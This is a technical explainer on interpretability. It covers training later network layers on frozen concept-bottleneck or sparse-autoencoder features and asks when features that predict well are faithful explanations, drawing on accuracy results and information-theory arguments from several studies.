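# Training later layers on frozen interpretable features: when predictive features are and are not faithful explanations

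## Frozen features, trained layers, and the difference between predictive and faithful

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The weights, which are the numbers that control each conversion, start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the last layer's output matches the answers in a set of examples. Because this training only adjusts the weights to improve the final output, the numbers produced by the middle layers usually have no meaning a person could put into words. Interpretability research tries either to find such meanings after training or to build them in beforehand.

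One way to build them in is to divide the network in two. The lower layers compute features: single numbers, each of which should track one thing a person can name. Engineers then freeze the lower layers, so that later training leaves their weights alone, and train the remaining layers to predict some outcome from the features. In symbols:

x → g(x) = z → f(z) = y

Here x is the input, g the frozen part, z the list of features, f the trainable part, and y the outcome the whole network predicts. If x is a photograph of a bird, g might give a score of 0.9 for "yellow belly" and 0.1 for "red wing", and f might use these and other scores to predict that the species is yellow warbler. "Yellow belly" and "red wing" are the features' descriptions, and the layer that outputs z is the interpretable layer.

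Ordinary training sends corrections from the output back through every layer, so a unit that began as a detector of yellow bellies can drift toward detecting whatever helps separate the species. Freezing g prevents this drift because the corrections stop at z, and the unit keeps computing exactly what it did before. But freezing does not establish that the unit ever detected yellow bellies, or how f uses its score.

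A forum post, *A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI*, extends the idea to a whole network. A language model labels the units of one layer, and training makes those units match their labels. The layer is then frozen, and the process repeats on the next layer. One commenter objected that a unit's activity can correlate well with a label even when the label explains little about what the unit does mechanically. To make that objection precise, we first need to explain where the features come from and then define some terms.

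### Two sources of features

A concept bottleneck model learns its features from labelled examples. Each training photograph is labelled with its species and the concepts present in it. Training pushes each unit of z toward the label of one concept, and f predicts the species from z alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such networks for knee X-rays, where ten clinical variables such as bone spurs lead to a grade of arthritis, and for a collection of 11,788 bird photographs (CUB), where 112 yes-or-no attributes lead to one of 200 species. The design is attractive because users can intervene on the concepts. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can overwrite that score and see how the predicted grade changes. Koh and colleagues trained g and f in several orders. In the order that matches the frozen set-up,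 g first learns the concepts, and f then learns to predict the outcome from g's scores.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They start from a network that somebody has already trained, usually a language model, which predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. At a chosen layer the model produces a list of numbers h, its activations. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, converts h into a much longer list z, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild h by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Training minimises

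‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance, so only a handful of features end up nonzero on any given input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a decomposition of this kind for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. The features arrive without names, and researchers supply the descriptions afterwards, for instance by looking at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains.

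A concept bottleneck starts with named concepts and trains a unit to match each one, while a sparse autoencoder learns its units first and someone labels them afterward. In both cases the label can fit the unit poorly. Researchers who combine the two methods disagree about how much to trust labels added afterward. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) advises against using the autoencoder's hidden layer directly as the bottleneck when interpretability is the main goal, and trains a separate layer of named concepts on top of a frozen image network. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead draws its concepts from an unsupervised pool, such as a sparse autoencoder, and passes a small selection of them to a linear predictor. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) inserts a frozen autoencoder into a language model and trains small added weight matrices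 around it.

### Predictive

A feature is predictive when it carries information about the outcome that later layers can use. The standard measure of the information is the mutual information between the features and the outcome,

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

where the capital letters stand for quantities that vary over a whole collection of photographs, Y being the true species. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the species before anyone looks at the features, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference, the amount by which knowing Z narrows down Y. It is zero when the two are independent.

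Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If 50 of the species have yellow bellies, a yellow-belly feature that is always right removes about 0.8 bits of uncertainty on average. That is modest, but eight well-chosen yes-or-no features would be enough to tell all 200 species apart.

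*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) shows that training a network to predict y from an intermediate layer amounts to maximising I(Z;Y) for that layer. Once g is frozen, however, I(Z;Y) is fixed for a given population of photographs. Training f can only make better use of the information in z, because no processing of z can recover information about the species that g has discarded.

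How much f can use depends on what kind of function f is. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans and are worthless to anyone unable to decrypt them. The remedy is to measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, write it as

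I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

where H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V can reach, without the features in the first term and with them in the second. A small case shows the difference. Let one species always have either a yellow belly or a dark cap but never both, let another have both or neither, and let all four combinations be equally common. The two features together settle the species completely. A single linear layer, which can only add up weighted scores, gets nothing from them, while a head with one more layer gets everything.

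Neither formula contains the features' descriptions. Swapping the descriptions "yellow belly" and "red wing" between two features leaves I(Z;Y), I_V(Z→Y) and the network's accuracy on species unchanged. High accuracy on the outcome is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the descriptions are right.

### Faithful, in two senses

Writers on interpretability often call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning, which is hard to check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, Guide Labs, August 2026) replaces this definition with five conditions. It treats a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads. An explanation assigns each variable a number, its contribution to the score of a particular answer. Three of the conditions concern the variable and its number, and the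 paper calls these three causal faithfulness.

The variable must be part of the computation that produces the output, a requirement called nativeness. A probe, which is a separate classifier trained to detect yellow bellies from a network's activations, does not meet this requirement because the species prediction never passes through it. The probe can be perfectly accurate even if the network ignores yellow bellies when predicting the species.

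The explanation must also predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it. This condition, called agreement, requires |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where Δℓ is the observed change in the answer's score, Δ̂ℓ is the change the explanation implies, and ξ is a stated tolerance. Suppose f is a single linear layer in which "yellow belly" has a weight of 2 for "yellow warbler". A feature value of 0.9 then contributes 1.8 to that species' score, and setting the feature to zero lowers the score by exactly 1.8. In a deeper f, the features can interact, so a list of separate contributions may get the change wrong.

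Finally, validity requires that training prepared the model for the intervention. If "yellow belly" never went above 1 in training, setting it to 50 shows how f extrapolates but very little about the feature's role on real photographs. Madsen and colleagues ask that edits to features stay within the range of values observed in training or use sampled concept values.

"Causal" here refers to effects within the network, not in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis very well without causing it. Changing the swelling score can change the model's predicted grade even if reducing a patient's swelling would not help the joint.

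The other two conditions, interpretation and coverage, make up semantic faithfulness. Interpretation requires that the description accurately state what the variable encodes. Coverage requires that the described variables together account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and that the explanation report the rest as a residual. An explanation that correctly assigns 5% of a prediction to "yellow belly" but leaves out the other 95% fails on coverage.

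Madsen and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two senses with a feature described as "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The explanation can correctly predict how much the output moves when the feature's value is raised by a given amount. All three causal conditions then hold. But part of that movement may be due to gender, which the description omits, so a reader who has only the word "sports" will attribute all of it to sports.

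Some of the five conditions are harder to meet than others. A linear head on top of the features guarantees nativeness and exact agreement, whatever the features encode, but no architecture guarantees an accurate description. Guide Labs built its language model, Steerling-8B, around these conditions, so the definitions suit that kind of design, but they apply just as well to a bird classifier.

Being predictive does not guarantee causal influence either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store features, grades claims about a feature on six levels. The claim that some decoder can read the feature's value from the activations is near the bottom. The claim that the network uses the feature is much higher and requires an intervention. The survey adds that a network may not use a feature even if the feature has a good description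 in words.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, found such a gap in sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 3, a family of Google language models. Across eight datasets, some features were useful for predicting when the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, but they explained poorly what produced the errors. Many of them tracked the prompt's format or topic. After filtering those out, the team changed the remaining features one at a time. At the words of the question and the answer options, these changes shifted the model's preferences more than changes to random features did. However, they seldom changed the answer, and the direction of their effect varied with the prompt's format and the order of the options.

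### Three places where the explanation can fail

Even if "yellow belly" reliably predicts the species in the bird network, it can fail as an explanation because the unit may actually respond to something that merely accompanies yellow bellies in the training photographs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a network that computes each concept score from a small, identifiable patch of the image. The usual concept labels for CUB are the same for every photograph of a species. With those labels, the scores for head concepts peaked close to the right part of the bird in 80% of the cases tested, but the scores for body concepts did so in only 18%. The scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mainly from the head, which is highly distinctive of the species. Labels made separately for each photograph narrowed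 the gap to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Yet with the species-wide labels, the network's concept scores had matched the labels about 90% of the time, so an ordinary check of concept accuracy would have given little sign of the problem.

A correct description can also be incomplete, because the feature's value carries information that the description leaves out. This is called leakage, and the "sports" feature is an example. Scores of 0.93 and 0.71 may both mean "yes, yellow belly", while the difference between them holds a clue to the species. Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which requires a unit to contain everything about its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. They point out that, in the worst case, the unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in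 *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes leakage about the outcome as I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), meaning that the network's representation Ĉ of whether the belly is yellow contains more information about the species Y than the true answer C does.

The prediction can also bypass the features. If f receives another summary of the photograph, ψ(x), alongside z, information about the species can reach the output without passing through anything that has a description. Designers sometimes add such a side channel on purpose, when the list of concepts is too short for the task. The channel can also be less visible, as in a concept embedding model, where each concept has a vector, f works from the vectors, and the user sees a single score per concept. Saralajew and colleagues found that a model of this type, with concept labels made for each photograph, identified 67.5% of the birds.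 A linear classifier working only from the displayed scores identified 52.2%, while one working from the vectors identified 68.6%, so the information missing from the scores was in the vectors, which the user does not see.

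## How later layers are trained on frozen features, and what keeps the features predictive

Training a concept bottleneck model means reducing two errors. L_C measures how far g's concept scores are from the concept annotations c. L_Y measures how far the outcome predicted by the head, f, is from the true outcome y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of reducing these errors, which differ in what f receives as input during training and in whether reducing L_Y can change g.

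### Three training orders

Independent training fits the two parts separately:

ĝ = argmin_g Σᵢ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)

f̂ = argmin_f Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The index i runs over the training examples, and argmin picks the function that minimizes the sum. The head learns only from the annotations, which record a yellow belly as either 1 or 0. It receives g's scores only after training, when the engineer connects the two parts.

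Sequential training fits g in the same way and then freezes it. Every training photograph passes through the frozen g, and the head learns from the resulting scores:

f̂ = argmin_f Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Joint training adjusts both parts at once, on a weighted sum of the two errors:

f̂, ĝ = argmin_{f,g} Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)]

When λ is zero, this is ordinary end-to-end training and the annotations have no influence. As λ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training, because any loss of concept accuracy outweighs any improvement in predicting the species.

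The gradient shows what freezing prevents. Training moves g's weights, θ, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and in joint training that direction depends on

∂L/∂θ = (∂L_Y/∂z)(∂z/∂θ) + λ ∂L_C/∂θ

The first term lets errors in the species prediction change the concept detectors. Suppose two species are hard to tell apart and neither has a yellow belly. Raising the "yellow belly" score slightly for one of them raises L_C only a little and may lower L_Y by more. Independent and sequential training leave out the first term, so species errors cannot change g in this way. Koh and colleagues saw the effect in a joint model for knee X-rays with λ set as low as 0.01. When they replaced the model's concept scores with the true values, its predicted grades became slightly less accurate.

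Independent training has a different weakness, which is that the head is trained without seeing g's errors. Suppose that in the annotations, belly colour and beak shape each determine which of two species a bird belongs to, but g predicts belly colour correctly 99% of the time and beak shape only 70% of the time. A head trained on the annotations may weight the two concepts equally, since each predicts the species perfectly there. If it does so and breaks ties at random, and g's errors on the two concepts are independent, it classifies 84.5% of birds correctly. A head trained on g's scores can learn to ignore beak shape and reach 99%.

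Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe this as a mismatch between training and testing. They treat sequential training as a compromise because it removes the mismatch while still training g without regard to the outcome. They add that it reduces leakage, though a frozen g can still leak. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore uses an independently trained model as his minimal-leakage baseline, because a head trained only on true concepts cannot have learned what else g's scores contain.

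*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) makes a stronger claim for the sequential order, that it ensures concepts remain faithful to their annotations. Freezing does guarantee that training the later layers will not worsen the match with the annotations, but it cannot improve on the match the first stage achieved. A feature can also match its annotations without matching its description. For example, a detector that learned from the labels to score the belly based on the head will still do so after freezing.

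The independent order does better when a person supplies the concepts. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that the independent model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once they replaced all ten concept scores with true values, the kind of input its head had trained on. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

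### Accuracy under each order

The knee X-ray task has 36,369 data points, each graded from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues measured error as the root mean square difference between the predicted and true grades. Sequential and joint training both gave an error of 0.418, independent training gave 0.435, and an end-to-end network, trained from image to grade without concepts, gave 0.441. So freezing g did not increase the error here, and the bottleneck models had lower error than the end-to-end network. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential model did as well as the end-to-end network did with all of it. The ten concepts suit the task unusually well because radiologists use the same clinical variables to assign the grade.

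The bird task was harder, with sequential training misidentifying 24.3% of birds, independent training 24.0%, joint training 19.9% and end-to-end training 17.5%. The sequential model's head was a single linear layer on top of g, which got 3.4% of individual concepts wrong, or almost four of the 112 concepts per bird. Because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same annotations, perfect concept predictions would identify nearly every bird, provided no two species have the same annotations. Most of the sequential model's errors therefore come from g.

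Two later studies repeated the comparison on the same birds. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used an older image network, VGG-16. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues ranked the 112 concepts by how much each adds to the ones before it, and trained separate linear heads on the first 8, the first 16 and so on up to all 112. They then trained a version in which learning to predict species did not change the concept detectors. The table gives the percentage of birds that each model identified using all 112 concepts.

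| Study | Independent | Sequential | Joint | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 76.0 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* | 77.51 | 75.35 | 78.75 | – |
| Chen, Lin and colleagues | – | 73.75 | 73.20 | – |

The advantage of joint training shrinks from more than four points in 2020 to nothing in 2026. Part of this advantage seems to depend on the form of the scores. Koh and colleagues let the joint head read raw scores of any size. When they converted the scores to probabilities, the joint model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the conversion makes training harder. In the 2023 study, the same change lowered the joint model's accuracy to 75.35%, the same as the sequential model's.

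Details of the training recipe matter at least as much as the training order. In the 2026 comparison, an ordinary sequential bottleneck identified 69.87% of the birds, almost four points fewer than the sequential model with ranked concepts. With only the 16 top-ranked concepts, training with the species corrections blocked reached 72.09%, compared with 63.24% for joint training. Chen, Lin and colleagues also report 70.38% for a model they call "independent", but they mean that it was trained separately for each number of concepts, so it does not belong in the table's first column.

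### Why the features stay predictive

Freezing g keeps I(Z;Y) constant over a fixed population of photographs. In practice, the engineer has to freeze more than the weights. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages of the data. These averages keep changing during training unless the engineer turns off the updates.

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, adds a ceiling. The prediction Ŷ is computed from Z alone, so for anyone who already knows Z, it adds nothing about Y. In symbols, I(Y;Ŷ|Z) = 0. The information that Z and Ŷ together carry about Y can be split up in two ways:

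I(Y;Z,Ŷ) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;Ŷ|Z) = I(Y;Ŷ) + I(Y;Z|Ŷ)

Dropping the term that equals zero leaves

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Y;Z) − I(Y;Z|Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;Z)

because mutual information is never negative. The argument works for an f of any depth, and for every layer inside f as well as for its output.

For an example with numbers, let Y be one of two equally common species and Z a yes-or-no feature that agrees with Y on 90% of the photographs of each. Before anyone looks at Z, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. Afterwards it is

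H(Y|Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

so the feature carries about 0.53 bits. The best possible head names whichever species Z indicates and is right 90% of the time. Adding layers cannot improve on this, because two photographs with the same value of Z must get the same answer.

Now suppose the photographs change, perhaps because a new season brings different plumage, and agreement falls to 60%. The weights of g are unchanged, but H(Y|Z) is now about 0.97, the feature carries only 0.03 bits, and no head can be right more than 60% of the time. If agreement fell to 10% instead, the feature would again carry 0.53 bits, because reversing its output would make it right 90% of the time. But the old head would misidentify 90% of the birds until someone retrained it to read the feature the other way round.

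Koh and colleagues tested a shift of this kind by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they changed which backgrounds went with which species. The sequential model's concept error was 7.2%, about twice its level on the ordinary photographs, and it misidentified 49.6% of the birds. The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7%. Koh and colleagues attribute the sequential model's lower error to many species sharing each concept, so that each concept appears against many backgrounds during training. The joint model misidentified 48.2%, so freezing itself made no visible difference to robustness.

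Joint training tends to make features more predictive of the outcome it trains on, because changes in z that help f lower L_Y. Freezing prevents drift and also preserves the features' information about one outcome even if somebody trains new later layers for another.

The frozen layer limits the total information available to later layers, but not how much of that information they can use. Several trainable layers on top of it may therefore do much better than a single layer within the same limit.

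### What freezing costs

How much freezing hurts performance depends on how well the features already suit the outcome. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, measured this effect in a small controller that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. The controller processed images with DINOv2, a network already trained on general images. DINOv2's features have no descriptions, so the experiment tests freezing but not interpretability.

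On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 manipulation tasks, the controller succeeded in 97.0% of trials when the vision network trained along with everything else, and in 77.2% when it was frozen. With a vision network of the same design that started from random weights and trained with the rest, the controller succeeded in 78.1%, so freezing cancelled the whole benefit of the earlier training. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap of almost twenty points is unlikely to be due to chance.

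To see what the controller was missing, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a small separate predictor to predict upcoming arm movements from the visual features. It explained 81% of the variation in the movements when the vision network was trainable and 24% when it was frozen. A small predictor measures only the information it can use, so it is hard to tell from these results whether DINOv2 lacked the fine spatial detail or kept some of it in a form that neither the predictor nor the controller could extract.

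A claim that features are predictive should say what they predict, as another comparison in the same study shows. The team substituted a vision network pretrained to classify labelled photographs and trained it together with the controller. A classifier could identify the robot's assigned task from the resulting features every time. But the features were poor guides to the robot's movements, and it completed 37.0% of its trials on the group of tasks where only the instruction reveals the goal.

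The bird experiments support the same conclusion. Chen, Lin and colleagues built their concept scores on a frozen general-purpose network, CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions. It did worse than networks they adjusted to the birds, and they attribute the gap to subtle attributes such as beak shape. When a network is frozen matters as much as whether it is frozen. In their comparison, freezing the image network after adjusting it to the concepts reduced accuracy little or not at all, but freezing it before it had learned the concepts did reduce accuracy.

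### Layers that depend on one another

Freezing can lower accuracy even when the frozen features retain all the necessary information. In end-to-end training, neighbouring layers adjust to each other, which researchers call co-adaptation. One unit might respond to yellow bellies and yellow leaves, another to yellow leaves only, and a unit in the next layer might subtract one from the other to isolate the bellies. Neither lower unit is much use without the subtraction. If an engineer freezes them and restarts the layers above from random weights, training has to find the combination again, and it may settle on a less accurate solution.

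In a classic experiment, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014, *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?*) froze the lower layers of a trained eight-layer image network, reset the upper layers and retrained them on the same images. Accuracy dropped when they split the network in the middle, and letting the lower layers train again removed the drop. Since the data and the frozen features were unchanged, the original solution was still available, so the drop must have come from the difficulty of retraining the upper layers.

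*Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) removes the adjustment between layers. It trains each layer to classify the image on its own, freezes it, and then trains the next. Every layer learns a few reference directions for each class, and its loss is lower when its activity points toward the directions for the correct class and away from the others. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the resulting network reached 83.08% accuracy, compared with 84.37% for a network with ordinary training. With a hundred classes, the gap was under one percentage point. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and far more varied photographs, the network reached 25.70%, compared with 71.59% for ordinary training.

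Each of those layers is trained directly to be predictive, but the network still falls far behind on ImageNet. This is probably because the features that best separate the classes at one layer are not the most useful inputs for later layers. An early layer trained with the rest of the network can keep an edge or texture feature that does little to predict the class until a later layer combines it with other features. The method changes the loss as well as freezing layers, so the ImageNet gap does not isolate the effect of freezing.

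Freezing layers late, after they have had time to adjust to one another, can preserve or improve accuracy. *SVCCA* (2017) describes a schedule for CIFAR-10 in which all layers start training together and the lowest stop first. In a ten-layer network, the third layer would stop three tenths of the way through training. The schedule saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images.

A linear head avoids the retraining problem. Fitting one layer with the usual classification loss is a convex problem, meaning that every local minimum is also a global one, so training approaches the best linear head from any starting point. If a linear head on frozen concepts performs poorly, the cause is therefore the information in the concept scores or the limits of a linear function. The risk that Yosinski and colleagues found applies when f is deep, such as when someone freezes an early layer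 of a large network and retrains everything above it.

### Repeating the procedure layer by layer

Engineers have long built networks one frozen layer at a time for reasons unrelated to interpretability. *Forward Thinking* (2017) trains a network with one hidden layer, freezes that layer, and passes all the training data through it to make a new data set. It then discards the output layer, adds a new hidden layer and trains again. Each step takes as little compute as training a shallow network. Accuracy drops whenever a new layer is added, then recovers.

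Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, added a person to the loop. They train layer i together with all the layers above it, while the layers below stay frozen. A user then looks at what each unit in layer i responds to and picks out the units that match a meaningful concept. Those units freeze, the others train again, and the user chooses again, until every unit has passed or no new ones do. Then the procedure moves up a layer. The loss in each round is

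L = L_pred + λ_s L_s + λ_c L_c

where L_pred is the prediction error, L_s penalises activity so that units respond selectively, and L_c penalises correlation with units that the user has already accepted, so that new rounds turn up new features. Because the layers above train at the same time, the candidates are predictive before anyone judges whether they are meaningful. Pan and Zhang report that the finished networks also resist adversarial attacks better, meaning small changes to an image that are designed to cause a mistake.

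The forum proposal for constructing interpretable AI, introduced earlier, gives the user's job to a language model. It builds on *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), in which one language model wrote a description of a unit in another. To test the description, a model used it to predict how strongly the unit would respond to a given text. The proposal uses such predictions as training targets, so each unit learns to match the activity that a language model predicts from its description. After each layer is frozen, the layers above it are trained on the original task before the process moves up to the next layer.

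The proposal does not specify a loss for the matching step. A natural choice would be Σₓ Σⱼ (hⱼ(x) − s(dⱼ, x))², where hⱼ(x) is the activity of unit j on input x, dⱼ is the unit's description, and s(dⱼ, x) is the activity the language model predicts from that description.

Its author expects the procedure to lower performance but leaves open by how much. The data processing inequality suggests that losses will build up, because each frozen layer limits the information available to all the layers above it. If each layer kept 95% of the information that reached it, ten layers would keep about 60%. The author suggests adding some units to each layer that need not match any description. These units would recover some performance and confine anything hard to interpret to a known part of the network, but they would also be a side channel.

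Another drawback is the computation required, since a language model has to describe every unit and then predict its activity on many inputs. Each description is also based on only a few examples of the unit's activity, so it may miss something important that those examples don't show. The author suggests remedies such as showing the language model which lower units feed most strongly into the one it is describing, and starting some way up the network, where units may be easier to describe.

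Some experimental evidence supports the commenter's objection that a description can correlate with a unit's activity without explaining what the unit does. The inputs that activate a unit most strongly show where its response peaks, but they reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. A "yellow belly" unit might also respond at half strength to autumn leaves, and a later layer might rely on that weaker response. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had produced for units in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. One test compared the texts that activated a unit with the texts that its description picked out. The other intervened on the unit to check whether the described concept affected the output through that unit. Even the descriptions given the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

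The proposal partly addresses this, because the matching step changes the unit to fit its description, which should make a poor description more accurate. However, the unit is trained to match the language model's prediction, so it will also learn that model's mistakes. Even a perfect match would only determine what the unit responds to, and later layers could still use the unit in ways the description does not suggest.

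In a related design for images, *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) trains units to match concept scores from CLIP, so nobody has to annotate the photographs. It has one layer for general concepts and another for specific ones. Both layers take input from the same pretrained network rather than from each other, so losses do not build up from one layer to the next, but the design also does not test stacking.

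Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, came closest to testing the proposal in a language model. They replaced one block in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small model, with a transcoder, a wider substitute trained to reproduce the block's output using 32,768 units, of which only 32 are active at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each unit. A second model, Llama 3 8B, then read each description along with a passage of text and predicted how active the unit should be, from zero to ten. Paulo and Belrose fed these predictions into Pythia in place of the units' real activity.

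With every unit simulated, Pythia predicted the next word about as well as a checkpoint from 10–15% of the way through its training. Deleting the block's output reduced performance by about the same amount. The descriptions caused only part of the decline, since using the transcoder with its real activity had already reduced performance to that of a checkpoint about 25% of the way through training.

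False alarms caused most of the remaining trouble. On average, the predictions correctly marked about 80% of a unit's inactive cases as inactive. With more than 32,000 inactive units at any moment, that means over 6,500 false alarms, against 32 units that should be active. Even 99% accuracy on inactive cases would leave more than 300 false alarms. Paulo and Belrose therefore rescaled the predictions to match each unit's real distribution of activity. This removed many false alarms but also made many units inactive that should have been active. Simulating this one block for a single word in each of 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions, which gives a measure of how much computing the proposal requires.

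Llama 3 8B is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might write more precise descriptions and make better predictions. Paulo and Belrose also did not train the units to match the predictions or retrain the layers above, the two steps of the proposal that could repair some of the damage.

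## Training a language model's later layers around a frozen sparse autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose left the rest of Pythia unchanged, so its later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. An obvious next step is to retrain those layers. Chen, Engels and Tegmark did this in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, but their inputs were easier because they used real feature values from a sparse autoencoder rather than values predicted from descriptions.

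### Adapting the model to its autoencoder

An autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ always differs somewhat from the true activations h, so replacing h with ĥ makes the model's predictions worse. In a 2024 experiment that Chen, Engels and Tegmark cite, inserting an autoencoder raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Most earlier work tried to solve this by improving the autoencoder, but Chen, Engels and Tegmark freeze it and change the model around it.

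They insert the autoencoder after layer ℓ, so that layer ℓ + 1 receives only ĥ. Any information that the features fail to capture is lost at that point. They also freeze the model's original weights and add a small trainable correction, called a low-rank adapter, to the weight matrices of each layer they want to adapt:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A is d by r and B is r by k, with r much smaller than either. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and r = 64, the adapter has 256,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4 million in W. Training adjusts only A and B, to minimise

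KL(ŷ, y)

Here y is the original model's set of probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and ŷ is the set produced with the autoencoder and adapters in place. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and increases as they differ more. Training uses the original model's output as the target instead of the true next token, so it needs no labels, but it also trains the modified model to copy the original's mistakes.

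Chen, Engels and Tegmark adapt only the layers after a JumpReLU autoencoder, but they can adapt every layer with a TopK autoencoder. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active features is the same for every input. A JumpReLU autoencoder keeps every value that exceeds the feature's own threshold, so the number varies, and adapters before it could reduce the loss by pushing more features over their thresholds. More information would get through, but there would be more active features to interpret on each token.

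If training changes only the later layers, each feature has exactly the same value on a given text as before. If training also changes the earlier layers, the frozen encoder's weights stay fixed but its input changes, so a feature can start responding to different texts.

### How much performance returns

For the main experiments, Chen, Engels and Tegmark used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and tested models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained the adapters on 15 million tokens and measured the loss on another million. Adaptation removed 30% to 55% of the loss the autoencoder had added, and worked better on the larger models.

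The added loss is often small even without adaptation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.08 to 0.24 nats per token for nine models, with 0.089 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An extra 0.089 nats lowers the probability the model gives the correct token by about 8.5% on (geometric) average. Halving the added loss would reduce that drop to a little over 4%.

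An alternative, called end-to-end training, is to train the autoencoder itself on the model's output. On the smallest Gemma 2 model, Chen, Engels and Tegmark reached a loss of 2.57 nats in 12 hours with adapters and in 243 hours with end-to-end training. On a smaller Llama model, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss than the adapters.

Adaptation helps most when a model contains several autoencoders. Their errors compound because each one receives activations that the previous one has distorted. With seven TopK autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B, one after every fourth layer, adaptation reduced the model's total loss from 7.83 nats to 2.78. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8. With three autoencoders, adaptation reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45, which is lower than the loss with a single autoencoder and no adapters. The improvement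 matters to researchers who want to trace how features in one layer affect features in another.

In a Gemma 2 model, adapting only the layer immediately after the autoencoder achieved 88.14% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. Adapting a single layer further up helped less. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a simple correction for regular errors in the reconstruction. Loss fell on average but rose on 37% of tokens.

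### Whether the features improve

Chen, Engels and Tegmark also ran SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoder features, on the 2-billion-parameter model with a TopK autoencoder. One test uses a classifier trained on biased data, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It removes the features most closely tied to gender and measures how well the classifier then identifies professions. Another test removes the features for one class and checks that only that class becomes harder to detect. Absorption, the last row of the table, occurs when a feature for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific feature already implies it, as "elephant" implies "grey".

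| Test | Without adapters | With adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a misleading cue (average) | 0.289 | 0.314 |
| Removing one class without harming others (average) | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.832 | 0.830 |
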